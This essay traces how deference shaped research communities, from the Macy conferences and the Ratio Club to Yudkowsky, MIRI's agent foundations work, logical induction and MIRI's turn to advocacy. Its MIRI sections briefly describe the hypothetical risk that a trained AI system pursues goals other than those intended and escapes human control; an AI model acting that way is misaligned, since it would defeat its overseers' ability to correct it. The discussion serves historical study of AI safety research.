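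Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the field in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). The field had no departments or degrees of its own then, and much of the discussion took place in invitation-only groups. The Macy conferences in New York brought together eminent people from many disciplines and eventually published their discussions. The Ratio Club in London excluded professors and published nothing.

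### Who came to the Macy conferences

The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, which existed to aid medical research, paid for ten conferences between 1946 and 1953. Its medical director, Frank Fremont-Smith, thought scientists in different disciplines had become isolated from each other. McCulloch chaired all ten. He and Fremont-Smith had attended a smaller gathering in 1942 with the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the social scientist Lawrence Frank. By March 1946 the group had grown into an invisible college of 21 core members, including Wiener, von Neumann and several psychologists. Fremont-Smith planned to allow at most five guests at a time.

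Newcomers often had trouble staying, as the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the conferences shows. Bateson and the ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson wanted the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson to join after he spoke in 1947, but others found his approach too loose and kept him out. Erikson was also uncomfortable with the talk of machines. That October the group heard Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, which holds that people perceive whole patterns rather than assembling them from separate sensations. McCulloch and his young collaborator Walter Pitts told Köhler that his theory had no empirical basis. Disappointed by his reception, the psychologist Molly Harrower threatened to resign, and she had left by 1949. In contrast, the physicist Heinz von Foerster became editor of the proceedings after one politely received talk in 1949, supposedly so that he could practise his English.

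So the people who remained were mostly those who liked this kind of conversation, which makes their enthusiasm weaker evidence that it was worth having. A few dissenters stayed, though. The neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard said at the first meeting that the brain works more like an analog device than a digital one, and he still said so in 1950. The psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie returned year after year to present ideas that Pitts and others attacked every time.

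The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy later sorted the discussions, about 54 in all, by topic. By far the largest topic, with 17 discussions, was the idea of brains and computers as logic machines, which he associated with McCulloch's own interests. Learning came up surprisingly rarely, although psychologists had a good deal to say about it. However, the categories are Dupuy's, and the members might have chosen to discuss logic machines under any chairman.

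### Mathematical prestige

McCulloch and Pitts had published their logical model of the nervous system in 1943. They treated a nerve cell as a unit that either fires or doesn't, depending on whether enough of the cells connected to it have just fired. A cell with two inputs computes "A and B" if it fires only when both are active, and "A or B" if one is enough. Connections that prevent firing supply "not", so networks of these cells can represent any statement in elementary logic.

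Few biologists or psychologists could assess this work. Kay, in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, calls the paper nearly incomprehensible and describes it as a classic often cited but seldom read. In *Warren and Walter*, a colleague who helped draw the figures admits to not having understood the paper at the time, and remembers that Pitts could out-think everyone else. The colleague is not reliable on every point, and recalls that McCulloch and Pitts were unaware of Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers, although McCulloch said in 1948 that seeing it had put him on the right track. But the admission of not understanding the paper is hard to doubt, and it suggests how much people around Pitts had to take on trust.

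War work added to the prestige of mathematics. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had designed a system to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to The New York Review of Books, the army chose a simpler design from Bell Laboratories because it would be ready sooner, and the Wiener–Bigelow system never saw combat. Nobody had shown that Wiener's theory beat its rivals in practice, though the army's choice doesn't count against his mathematics.

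At the first Macy conference, Wiener and von Neumann said that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, though no economist or political scientist ever attended. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld then asked for a separate meeting to introduce social scientists to the new ideas, and Robert Merton attended it that September. Some participants changed how they worked. Alex Bavelas, who studied small groups, arrived as a follower of Gestalt psychology but had moved towards the terms of information theory by 1951. In 1952 Kubie played down psychoanalytic theory and presented himself as a kind of naturalist who observed emotions.

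Some of this was surely ordinary learning, and Bavelas's experiments may have been better for it. But two of the group's mathematical members thought the social scientists' deference to mathematics had gone too far. Bigelow told the social scientists in 1952 that they had surrendered to a fascination with mathematics. Wiener had already written in *Cybernetics* that he could not share Mead's and Bateson's hopes for applying his methods to society, mainly because social statistics seldom cover a long enough period under constant conditions.

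The mathematicians did not defer to each other in this way. In 1949 von Neumann sent the conference a message arguing, from a calculation, that the brain had too few nerve cells to account for human abilities. He concluded that there must be further mechanisms, perhaps in the chemistry inside each cell. This called the McCulloch–Pitts model into question, and the physiologists present were pleased, though they could not check the calculation. Pitts then showed that it was wrong. Von Neumann was one of the most admired mathematicians alive and Pitts was 25, but their standing had no bearing on whether the calculation was correct.

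McCulloch also let people test his own ideas. He and Pitts had proposed that rhythms in the brain scan the cortex, which helps people recognise a shape or a musical chord. According to *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012), McCulloch invited the British physicist Donald MacKay to his laboratory for 1951, partly to test this theory. MacKay's results refuted the proposed mechanism, and McCulloch reported this quite cheerfully at the last Macy conference.

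### Ashby's random numbers

The best-documented clash took place in March 1952, when the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby came as a guest to present a machine he called the Homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a magnet that swung in response to the others. If a magnet swung too far, switches kept changing the machine's settings almost at random until all four magnets stayed within limits. Ashby thought animals adapt to their surroundings on the same principle.

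Bigelow, Pitts and the engineer Jerome Wiesner questioned Ashby closely. Bigelow said that the machine might be a beautiful replica of something, "but heaven only knows what". Pitts asked what the randomness contributed, since any other sequence of numbers would have done as well as the one Ashby took from a table of random numbers. Ashby more or less agreed, and said he had only wanted to show that random settings could work.

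In his second talk, Ashby asked whether a machine could beat its designer at chess, and proposed that random variation could supply moves the designer had not thought of. Wiesner compared this to looking for one card in a pack. If the searcher looks at each card only once, the order makes no difference, but a random search may mean looking at some cards twice. In a pack of 52, finding the card takes an average of 26.5 looks if no card is repeated, and 52 if each card is drawn at random and put back.

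Ashby resisted the objections, but later worked through them in his journal and decided that he had misplaced his emphasis on randomness. By then his paper was in press. When it came out, the psychologist W. E. Hick, a fellow member of the Ratio Club, published the same criticism. The statistician Leonard Savage had made a similar point against MacKay at the previous year's conference. The critics at the Macy conference were right, at least about efficiency, and in this instance an invitation-only meeting identified a flaw in a researcher's work, as people hope referees will.

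Von Foerster recalled in a memoir that Bigelow interrupted almost every sentence of Ashby's second talk. Von Foerster, who was the editor, did not want the interruptions in the transcript, so he appealed to McCulloch, who made Bigelow wait for the discussion. Bigelow and Wiesner then made 12 of the 14 contributions to it. The published transcript omits the interruptions, so other transcripts may also make the meetings look calmer than they were. Ashby called his first talk "highly successful" in his journal, but a less confident guest might have been put off for good.

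### Wiener's break with McCulloch and Pitts

Wiener and von Neumann missed the Macy conference of March 1951 and every later one. Wiener's well-known quarrel with McCulloch, Pitts and their colleagues began in 1952, so it cannot be why he stopped coming. MIT had used his fame to help recruit them to a research group on the nervous system. Soon after the group formed, Wiener ended all contact with its members and did not tell them why.

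Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman write that his wife, Margaret, who detested McCulloch's bohemian way of life, turned Wiener against the group with a false story about its younger members and the Wieners' daughter. Neil Smalheiser's article on Pitts describes irritation that built up more slowly. Wiener was supervising Pitts's doctoral thesis, worried that it was not progressing, and thought Pitts's friends were distracting him with their schemes. The two explanations are compatible, and neither involves a scientific disagreement.

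Pitts suffered most. He was largely self-taught, and his career had depended on a few famous men recognising his ability. After Wiener dropped him he never finished his thesis, and he gradually withdrew from scientific work. The dispute was not about evidence, so evidence could not settle it, and no department or society was responsible for bringing the two sides together. The other members of the group depended less on Wiener and carried on. In 1959 they published a landmark paper on frog vision, with McCulloch and Pitts among its authors.

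The damage the break did to cybernetics as a whole is hard to estimate. The Macy conferences continued without Wiener until 1953. But Wiener, the field's best-known theorist, no longer spoke to the group best placed to test his ideas about the brain, although they worked at the same university.

### The bandwagon

In 1950 Gerard warned his colleagues that they were becoming too sure of themselves. He said he had got more new ideas from these meetings than from any similar experience, but members had at first offered their ideas in an "as if" spirit and were now saying much the same things as though they were true. *Time* and other magazines had begun to write about cybernetics, and Gerard thought both the publicity and the claims were excessive. He also warned against relying on mathematical models that nobody could test by observation.

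Claude Shannon, who worked at Bell Laboratories and attended three of the conferences, gave a more influential warning. In 1948 he had shown how to measure information in bits. A message that picks out one of eight equally likely possibilities carries three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. The measure ignores what the message means, which suits telephone engineering but limits its use in psychology. Researchers in many fields still adopted it. In 1955 the chairman of the engineers' professional group on information theory asked whether its members should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

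Shannon replied in 1956 with a one-page editorial, "The Bandwagon". Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes its main complaints, which were that people had perhaps "ballooned" information theory beyond its accomplishments and that the subject was "not necessarily relevant" to psychology, economics and other social sciences. Shannon expected some of information theory's concepts to prove useful in other fields, but he wanted people to establish this by forming hypotheses and testing them, instead of carrying over words such as "entropy". He also asked colleagues to publish fewer and better papers.

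Shannon's warning deserves particular weight because he had more to gain than anyone from other people's deference, but he was a little too pessimistic about psychology. In 1952 Hick had reported that the time people take to choose grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so each doubling of the options adds roughly the same delay. Psychologists still cite this as Hick's law. Hick found it by measuring reaction times, which is the sort of work Shannon was asking for.

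### Why cybernetics did not last in the United States

After ten meetings, McCulloch summed up what the Macy group had agreed on. He wrote that its most notable agreement was that members had learned to know each other a bit better and "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves". Fremont-Smith had hoped for something closer to a unified science. The assistant editor, Hans-Lukas Teuber, thought the last conference went so badly that he threatened to resign if anyone published the discussions.

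In *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), Steve Heims looks to the surrounding society to explain the Macy conferences. He studied how elite groups with shared assumptions set a field's priorities, including who gets money and what gets published, and he thought the Cold War had influenced what this group considered worth pursuing. The Cold War also affected attendance, because von Neumann and Bavelas had taken on secret work they could not discuss. Heims, originally a physicist, found that some of the social science had only a "thin scientific veneer". Parts of cybernetics went into artificial intelligence and cognitive science, but the alliance with social science that Mead and Bateson wanted never became a discipline.

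The historian Ronald Kline gives more weight to the name in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015). Researchers used "cybernetics" for different things, from the mathematics of control to grand theories of society, while journalists and novelists associated it with robots. American scientists who used its methods increasingly called their work something else, often a kind of information or computer science. The American Society for Cybernetics, founded in 1964, failed to win the subject a secure place in universities.

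Wiener's standing may also have driven people away. John McCarthy, who introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, later wrote that he chose it partly to escape the association with cybernetics. He thought the field's focus on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. If other young researchers felt the same way, deference to a founder kept some of the most able potential recruits out of cybernetics.

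Another, simpler problem was that few people's careers depended on cybernetics surviving. Nearly everyone at the Macy conferences had a post in another discipline and could return to it. This also protected dissenters such as Delbrück, who lost nothing by walking out.

### The rules of the Ratio Club

John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, had the idea for a British group in July 1949. *The Ratio Club*, by Husbands and Holland, prints the letter in which he proposed it to Grey Walter, a Bristol researcher who was building small robots that could steer towards a light. Bates wanted a dining club with a closed membership, easy chairs, a blackboard and as little conventional scientific formality as possible. He wrote that he knew about 15 people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and having had them that early became a condition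 of membership. Another rule barred professors, and any member who became one was supposed to resign.

The condition about Wiener was partly national pride. Wiener had written that the British were well informed but had made less progress than the Americans in unifying the subject. Many British biologists had learned about feedback while working on radar or gunnery during the war, or from the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik. In principle, the rule selected people with independent impressions, who had reached the ideas before reading them in a famous book. Bates did not apply it strictly, and seems to have relaxed it for the engineer John Westcott, who had spent a year in Wiener's laboratory. The members also had their own hero in Craik, who had died in a cycling accident in 1945 at the age of 31. Walter thought the Americans were following the same lines as Craik "but with much less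 sparkle and humour". At the first meeting, someone proposed calling the group the Craik Club.

The club eventually had 21 members, most of them physiologists, psychiatrists and others who studied the brain. Ashby, MacKay, Walter and Hick belonged, as did the physicist Thomas Gold and Horace Barlow, a doctoral student working on vision. The zoologist John Pringle wanted a mathematician or two to keep the biologists in order, so he and Gold proposed Turing, and everyone agreed. The statistician Jack Good joined last.

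The Ratio Club met in a basement of the hospital, at first every month. Members heard a talk, then ate, drank and argued. Bates used a table of random numbers to set the order in which members introduced their work. After that he let people volunteer, but sometimes pressed a member to speak if he thought the programme needed balance. Turing talked about educating a digital computer and later about how patterns form in living things. Philip Woodward, a mathematician who worked on radar, taught the biologists information theory. The club also spent an evening on telepathy, and Ashby drew up a list of topics that included how to reorganise the Civil Service on cybernetic lines.

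McCulloch gave the Ratio Club's opening talk on 14 September 1949, and it disappointed almost everybody. Bates, who had heard him speak six times, complained that he kept "chunks of his purple stuff stored parrot-wise". Ashby wrote in his journal that McCulloch undoubtedly had brains but that the club had little to learn from him. Turing, whom McCulloch visited in Manchester later that month, called him a charlatan. These men did not defer to the chairman of the Macy conferences, though prejudice was part of the reason. Bates told Walter that he found all Americans less clever than they seemed to think they were. The talk was also a popular one that McCulloch had been giving since 1946, and he had delivered a much better paper at a medical conference that week. The members came round to him, and in July 1953 they spent a whole meeting on his work.

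### Did the no-professors rule work?

The rule kept out at least one leading scientist, the nerve researcher J. Z. Young, who was professor of anatomy at University College London. When Ashby proposed him in 1952, Donald Sholl, a member who worked in Young's department, wrote to Bates in protest. Sholl valued the club because questions of academic status did not arise there and he did not have to be on his guard. Young did not become a member but came to several meetings as a guest.

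There is also some evidence that members argued freely. In 1950 Ashby tried to infer how much information an animal's genes must contain from how complicated the animal is. Gold refuted this by pointing out that a single bit of information can produce complex organisation once the machinery to do so exists. Hick, another member, criticised Ashby in print. Both men were younger than Ashby. But nobody kept detailed records, so most of what is known about the atmosphere comes from letters and the memories of people who had enjoyed themselves, and members with less to say about the meetings may have left no account. Those who did recall them remembered Barlow and Gold as especially active in debate, and Pringle as the one who gently brought it back to the point.

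Members still differed in seniority, even though the club banned professors. Their ages ran from the twenties to the late forties. Ashby directed research at a psychiatric hospital, Eliot Slater was a senior member of staff at the National Hospital, and the vision scientist William Rushton had been Barlow's tutor. Husbands and Holland do not name anyone who resigned on becoming a professor, so it is unclear whether the club enforced that part of the rule. The club may have ended before many members were promoted.

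The larger difficulty is that Bates had chosen most of the members himself. He told the first meeting that the list came from a network of his friends and was somewhat arbitrary. Pat Merton suggested Barlow and MacKay suggested Westcott, but Bates issued the invitations, and he spoke of wanting people "of the right sort". When Good asked to join after a lively evening as a guest, Bates replied that there was no formal procedure, that he personally thought Good would be an asset, and that perhaps his view would become the consensus, which it did. Bates then closed the list, partly because the room was small. Ashby wanted to turn the club into an open scientific society, but the others refused.

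So the rule reduced deference to rank during the discussions, but Bates alone still decided who took part. The same problem can arise wherever a few people control entry, including on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. It probably did little damage at the Ratio Club. Bates does not seem to have used his position to promote a theory of his own, and he had no control over other people's jobs, grants or publications. People he left out missed the discussions but could still publish in the usual journals.

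His selection left the group narrow. It had no women and no social scientists, and even members who quarrelled had similar enthusiasms. They were as excited about information theory as anyone at the Macy conferences in New York. The first issue of the field's main journal came from a London symposium in 1950, and club members wrote 14 of its 22 full papers.

### How the club ended

By the end of 1951 at least half the members had missed each of the last three meetings. Most of the absentees lived outside London. Woodward had to use his annual leave to come, and Walter had trouble paying for the train. Bates considered several remedies, including doubling the membership, and the members settled on fewer meetings with two talks each. This worked for a while, but there were only three meetings in 1954 and two in 1955.

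Turing had died in 1954. Other members had families and more demanding jobs, and several were becoming well known. Husbands and Holland suggest that cybernetics had also become too respectable for a club that had enjoyed being slightly against the establishment. Nine people came to a reunion in November 1958 and discussed inviting younger members, but nothing came of it. Bates noted that Ashby, once keen on founding a society, had sent word that he was not interested.

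### What the members achieved

Husbands and Holland judge the Ratio Club partly by its members' careers, which were impressive. Seven were or became Fellows of the Royal Society, many held chairs, and four came close to winning a Nobel Prize. The Macy group would look just as impressive by this measure, since it included Wiener, von Neumann and Mead, and had Shannon as a guest.

This is very weak evidence about whether either group helped. Macy participants were often famous before they arrived, and Bates was good at finding the unusually clever people he wanted. Turing had published his paper on computable numbers 13 years before the club first met, and Pringle had recorded from single nerve cells in insects in 1938. A fair test would compare the members with equally promising scientists whom nobody invited. Azoulay and colleagues made a similar comparison for prizewinners' papers, but no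 one has done so for these groups. The one obvious comparison counts against the club, because Young, whom it turned down, had a distinguished career without it.

*The origins of British cybernetics* (Holland and Husbands, 2011) contrasts the later Macy conferences, which had wide influence through their published transcripts, with the Ratio Club, which influenced science through its members. Any reader could learn from the transcripts and see who had objected to what, but readers interested in the club have to rely on what its members said about themselves.

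Barlow is the clearest case. He first saw Shannon's papers when Bates sent them with the invitation to join, and he learned the theory largely from Woodward's talks. He then proposed that the eye and brain recode sensory signals to remove repetition, an idea that helped to shape the study of vision. When later measurements of nerve cells did not fit it well, he changed his mind and argued that the brain makes use of repetition instead. In 2001, half a century after those evenings, Barlow said that much of his later work had come from them. Someone with his interests would probably have come across Shannon's theory within a few years anyway. But his account is better evidence than a list of honours, because he could say which papers he had read, who had sent them and what he had done with them.

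## Yudkowsky, MIRI and the agent foundations agenda

Jack Good, the last person to join the Ratio Club, argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and that people would have to hope the first one was docile enough to show them how to control it. Wiener had given a similar warning five years earlier. Both men were well known, yet hardly anyone researched the problem over the next few decades.

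Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon 2024) recounts that the founders at first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky looked into the question and decided that he had been completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute, which took the name MIRI ten years later, had turned to what he called Friendly AI and researchers now call alignment.

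### Why people deferred to Yudkowsky

For several years Yudkowsky was almost the only person working on the subject. According to MIRI's own history, he wrote his main blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI between 2006 and 2012. Readers call the best known of them the Sequences, and the discussion site LessWrong grew out of them. So one person had supplied the main arguments that AI was dangerous, many of the standards readers used to judge arguments, and the site where they discussed both.

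MIRI then hired from this readership. Jessica Taylor, who had finished a master's degree at Stanford and had an offer from Google, chose MIRI in 2015. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor writes that she thought alignment was more important than anything Google would have her do, and that she wanted to work with people who organised their conversations and decisions around the Sequences. *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* describes recruitment a few years later. Shlegeris helped run workshops on AI risk, interviewed engineers, and once toured East Coast meetups for readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog with much the same audience.

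Taylor had worked out several of the ideas in the Sequences before she read them, so her agreement was partly independent. But people who had thought about the same questions and reached different answers were much less likely to apply to MIRI. MIRI also wanted what its leaders called an extremely close fit in "research taste". An outsider who saw a dozen able people agreeing with Yudkowsky could not easily tell how many had been persuaded by evidence and how many had joined because they already agreed.

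Outsiders with relevant expertise could not settle the matter either. Philosophers had studied decision theory for decades, and logicians knew the mathematics that MIRI used, but each could judge only part of the work. Rice and Manheim (2022) observe in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* that none of the academic disciplines MIRI's work draws on has embraced or fully evaluated it. Philosophers, for example, mostly compared two established theories of rational choice, while MIRI worked almost entirely on a new one of its own.

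Yudkowsky's manner of arguing also attracted people. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a discussion that followed a series of long written debates between Yudkowsky and other researchers, one reader said he had a coherent worldview that explained many things at once, while other people seemed only to produce sentences that were "not absurd". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had debated him, was sceptical of this way of thinking about the future and thought Yudkowsky oversold it. Rohin Shah, another opponent, thought that anyone reasoning about something so uncertain should spread their belief over many possible futures instead of concentrating on one. Readers can check whether a worldview is coherent much more easily than whether it is true, so coherence probably won Yudkowsky more trust than it should have. He deserves credit, though, for spending months arguing in public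 with his most capable critics.

People still defer to Yudkowsky, although he no longer has the subject to himself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* still traces modern alignment to his work. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who are hostile to his views, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community had "a central figure" but no central argument for them to answer.

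### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

In 2014 MIRI published its first technical agenda, usually called agent foundations. The agenda concerned how an ideal agent should reason and decide when it is part of the world it reasons about. Textbook theories of rational choice assume an agent that stands outside its environment and knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real machine is smaller than its environment, can be copied or altered, and has limited time to reason.

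One of the problems concerned mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. One example is the claim that the 10^100th digit of π after the decimal point is a 7. Nobody has computed that digit, and a sensible person would put the chance at one in ten. But calculation would prove or refute the claim, and the ordinary rules of probability assign 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every refutable one. A reasoner who followed these rules perfectly would already know the digit. The rules therefore give no guidance to anyone who has to act before finishing the calculation.

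This matters for AI because the output of a computer program is also a mathematical fact. A machine deciding whether to replace itself with an improved version needs to predict what the new version will do, and it usually cannot run every case in advance. A programmer who wants assurance about the machine has the same difficulty.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a solution called logical induction. They treated a reasoner's probability for a statement as the market price of a contract that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. A good reasoner would learn to price "this digit of π is a 7" at 10 cents, because about a tenth of π's digits are 7s. If a reasoner keeps charging 5 cents instead, for one distant digit after another, a trader who knows only that frequency can buy a thousand contracts for $50, collect about $100 when the digits are eventually computed,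 and repeat this indefinitely.

Garrabrant and colleagues turned this into a definition. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably quickly could make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. They proved that the prices of such a reasoner settle down over time and in the limit obey the ordinary laws of probability. They also proved that it learns patterns, such as the frequency of 7s, long before it could prove anything about the individual cases. The paper included an algorithm that meets the definition by simulating a growing list of trading strategies and each day setting prices at which their combined trades can make almost no money.

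The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run, so they provide little information about how good the prices are on any particular day. Still, it was the first definite answer to the question, and mathematicians could check the proofs without trusting anyone at MIRI. Newcomers therefore had little need to defer to others about whether the results were true, but they had to take largely on trust that the question was worth years of their time.

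Decision theory, where Benson-Tilsen worked, is similar. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Researchers connected with MIRI studied a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it will cooperate with a copy of itself. Programs that can read each other's code can therefore avoid the mutual defection that is unavoidable in the standard analysis. The mathematics is again sound, but its bearing on the safety of actual AI systems is debatable.

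### The case for starting early

In its technical research agenda, excerpted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI made the modest claim that theoretical work done now would make it easier to design aligned AI later. Nate Soares, who led MIRI from 2015 to 2023, gave a fuller argument in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), which appeared under his name although several staff members wrote parts of it.

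Soares began with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. AI developers might likewise train a system for one goal and end up with a very capable system that pursues another. He thought nobody, including himself, understood words like "optimization" and "aiming" well enough to prevent this. His remedy was "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. For instance, mathematicians in 1700 were confused about infinity, but students today need not be, because later mathematicians found better concepts. Soares also expected that some confusions could be cleared up only after others had been, in which case adding more people near the deadline would not make up for a late start.

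But MIRI's supporters disagreed about what the mathematics would eventually be for. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments:

- The work produces some useful understanding, whether or not it is the best use of a researcher's time.
- Alignment is hopeless until people are less confused about what agents are, even if no exact theory results.
- An exact theory would let someone build at least one advanced AI system from the ground up and understand it.
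- An exact theory would let people predict how any AI system will behave, including one built by methods nobody understands.

The third is roughly the claim that there is a system we can understand, and the fourth that we can understand every system. The fourth demands far more of the theory, but the third helps only if developers agree to use it. Critics mostly attacked the third. Shah, for example, worried about the number of steps between a theory of ideal agents and a working machine, because an inexact theory becomes less reliable with each step.

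Rice and Manheim found that supporters sometimes moved between these arguments or didn't specify which one they were making, and that much of the debate had taken place in private or in scattered forum posts. A newcomer would have had to piece together the case for agent foundations before checking it. Many people presumably joined because they found the problems absorbing and trusted that Yudkowsky and Soares knew how those problems fitted in.

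### Accounts from inside

Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, gave an unusually candid endorsement, which Soares quoted in the 2018 update. Without the idea of deconfusion, she wrote, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". She noted that MIRI had got very excited about logical induction, which contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering, and had worried about whether publishing it was dangerous. With the idea in mind, she thought MIRI was taking "a straight shot" at the critical problem. Salamon was not a neutral witness, but her remark shows how much a favourable view of MIRI's work depended on accepting one concept. Outside reviewers for MIRI's largest prospective funder, who assessed the work without that concept, were considerably less impressed.

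Taylor also has good memories of MIRI, where she found the research great fun at first, did some of her best work, including on logical induction, and made many lasting friends. But her post is much harsher overall, and is mainly about the distress that she and others went through in and around MIRI in 2017. MIRI's leaders had come to expect human-level AI soon, and she did not. She recalls someone in the community telling her that to hold her view she must think herself better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging whose reasoning to trust. She also says that people discouraged her from publishing her own forecast, because open discussion of the subject might bring dangerous AI closer.

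In the first of these stories, deference is enforced almost purely by argument, because disagreeing with the leader is treated as claiming to be cleverer than the leader. Taylor does not attribute the remark to MIRI's management, and she added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this reasoning. In another example, Taylor says Salamon objected to a critic causing a MIRI employee to "downvote Eliezer in his head", on the grounds that the community would then no longer agree on who its leaders were. Salamon later said she had been concerned about bias, since the critic was encouraging only downvotes.

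Soares disputed parts of the account. In a comment on a later post of Taylor's, which appears in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, he wrote that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", that they had long had trouble understanding each other, and that he appreciated her research. Nobody else can now establish what people said in those conversations. The secrecy she describes is much less in doubt, because MIRI announced a version of it.

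### Private by default

In November 2018 Soares said that MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. The new work, begun in 2017, involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions. One aim was to find a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks through many small adjustments.

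Soares's main worry was that a real advance in understanding might also help people build more powerful AI, as probability theory did when it became central to machine learning. Other advances, such as interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors in a calculation, make computers more trustworthy but no faster. Soares did not think anyone could tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make. He also reported that researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought in case an idea turned out to be dangerous, and that they thought more freely in closed meetings. He doubted that outsiders would miss much, because people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood their purpose. He compared the current research to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

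The comparison with Faraday works against him, because Faraday published his experiments in the *Philosophical Transactions* for more than twenty years, and Maxwell built his theory by reading them. The fly group's experience also works against him, since the group won over sceptics by sending them the flies.

MIRI expected that keeping research private would make it harder to attract and assess researchers, reduce criticism from scientists elsewhere, and give donors less to judge it by. It called these drawbacks substantial and expected to face most of them in full. The loss of criticism was probably the worst, because the community already relied heavily on a few people's judgement. Soares conceded that outsiders would have to recognise progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. After 2018 outsiders could not see most of the work, so they had to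 trust Soares and Yudkowsky to believe in it.

The policy also applied within the organisation. Taylor recalls that MIRI had already told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, and to go through an executive who could connect people with similar projects. Under such a rule, even colleagues may be unable to form an independent impression.

### Failure and the turn to the public

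Two years later Soares announced that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Because the work was private, outsiders could not tell whether the idea was bad, the execution was poor, or the judgement that it had failed was premature.

MIRI's complaint was that research was moving too slowly, not that logical induction or the other published theorems were wrong. Its leaders had come to expect powerful AI sooner, and they no longer believed that their own research or anyone else's would be ready in time. MIRI now states on its website that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency".

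MIRI's leaders deserve credit for telling donors that their main programme had failed, which few research organisations do. They had also reversed themselves in public once before, around 2003. But no experiment or outside critic had forced the latest decision, so followers could not check the reasons for the new pessimism any better than they could check the reasons for the earlier hope. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", a post that treated human extinction as nearly certain. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* takes the impact of that post, which contained little substantial argument, as evidence of how much weight people gave to his opinion.

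ChatGPT then created a large new audience. In early 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House briefing. According to Bourgon, the public and policymakers responded much more sensibly than MIRI had expected. MIRI began to prioritize policy and communications over research.

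This time some of the disagreement was public. In a note included in Bourgon's announcement, a dissenting colleague argued that research was still MIRI's main strength and that technical work to support safety standards would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only put people off technical research. A reader of *MIRI’s June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked how Garrabrant and the other agent foundations researchers would make a living, and was told that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research.

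In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That winter MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025). A reader of the appeal pointed out that donors had no list of outputs or budgets by which to judge the organisation. Soares had foreseen this in 2018 as one of the drawbacks of keeping MIRI's work private.

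By 2026 MIRI was mainly an advocacy organisation with a group working on governance. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily news service about AI and listed a draft treaty, six governance papers for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, and an article in *The Hill* calling for a global halt. In October, Gioino (2026) reported that Soares, now MIRI's president, had stopped saving for retirement and thought humanity more likely than not had less than ten years left (*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). In its updates that autumn, MIRI cited calls for a possible slowdown, made by the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees, as a sign that the global conversation had begun.

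### Benson-Tilsen and Wei Dai

The change of strategy raised the awkward question of why people had spent years on the mathematics. Benson-Tilsen took it up in *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025). When people asked him in about 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would say that it would show what kinds of agents are possible, and from there how someone might set an AI's values. He now wishes he had said that he did it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and because it seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics. He thought his original explanation was also true.

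He believed that many others had done the same, and that as a group they had put too much into technical research and too little into what he called "social victory", persuading everyone not to build dangerous AI. He called this a correlated failure and blamed deference in general more than any one person. He thought people could not stop deferring, so he asked them to say when they were doing it. If people say "Yudkowsky thinks X", listeners can examine Yudkowsky's reasons and check whether he really thinks X. If they all just assert X, it looks like a consensus, and critics have nobody in particular to argue with.

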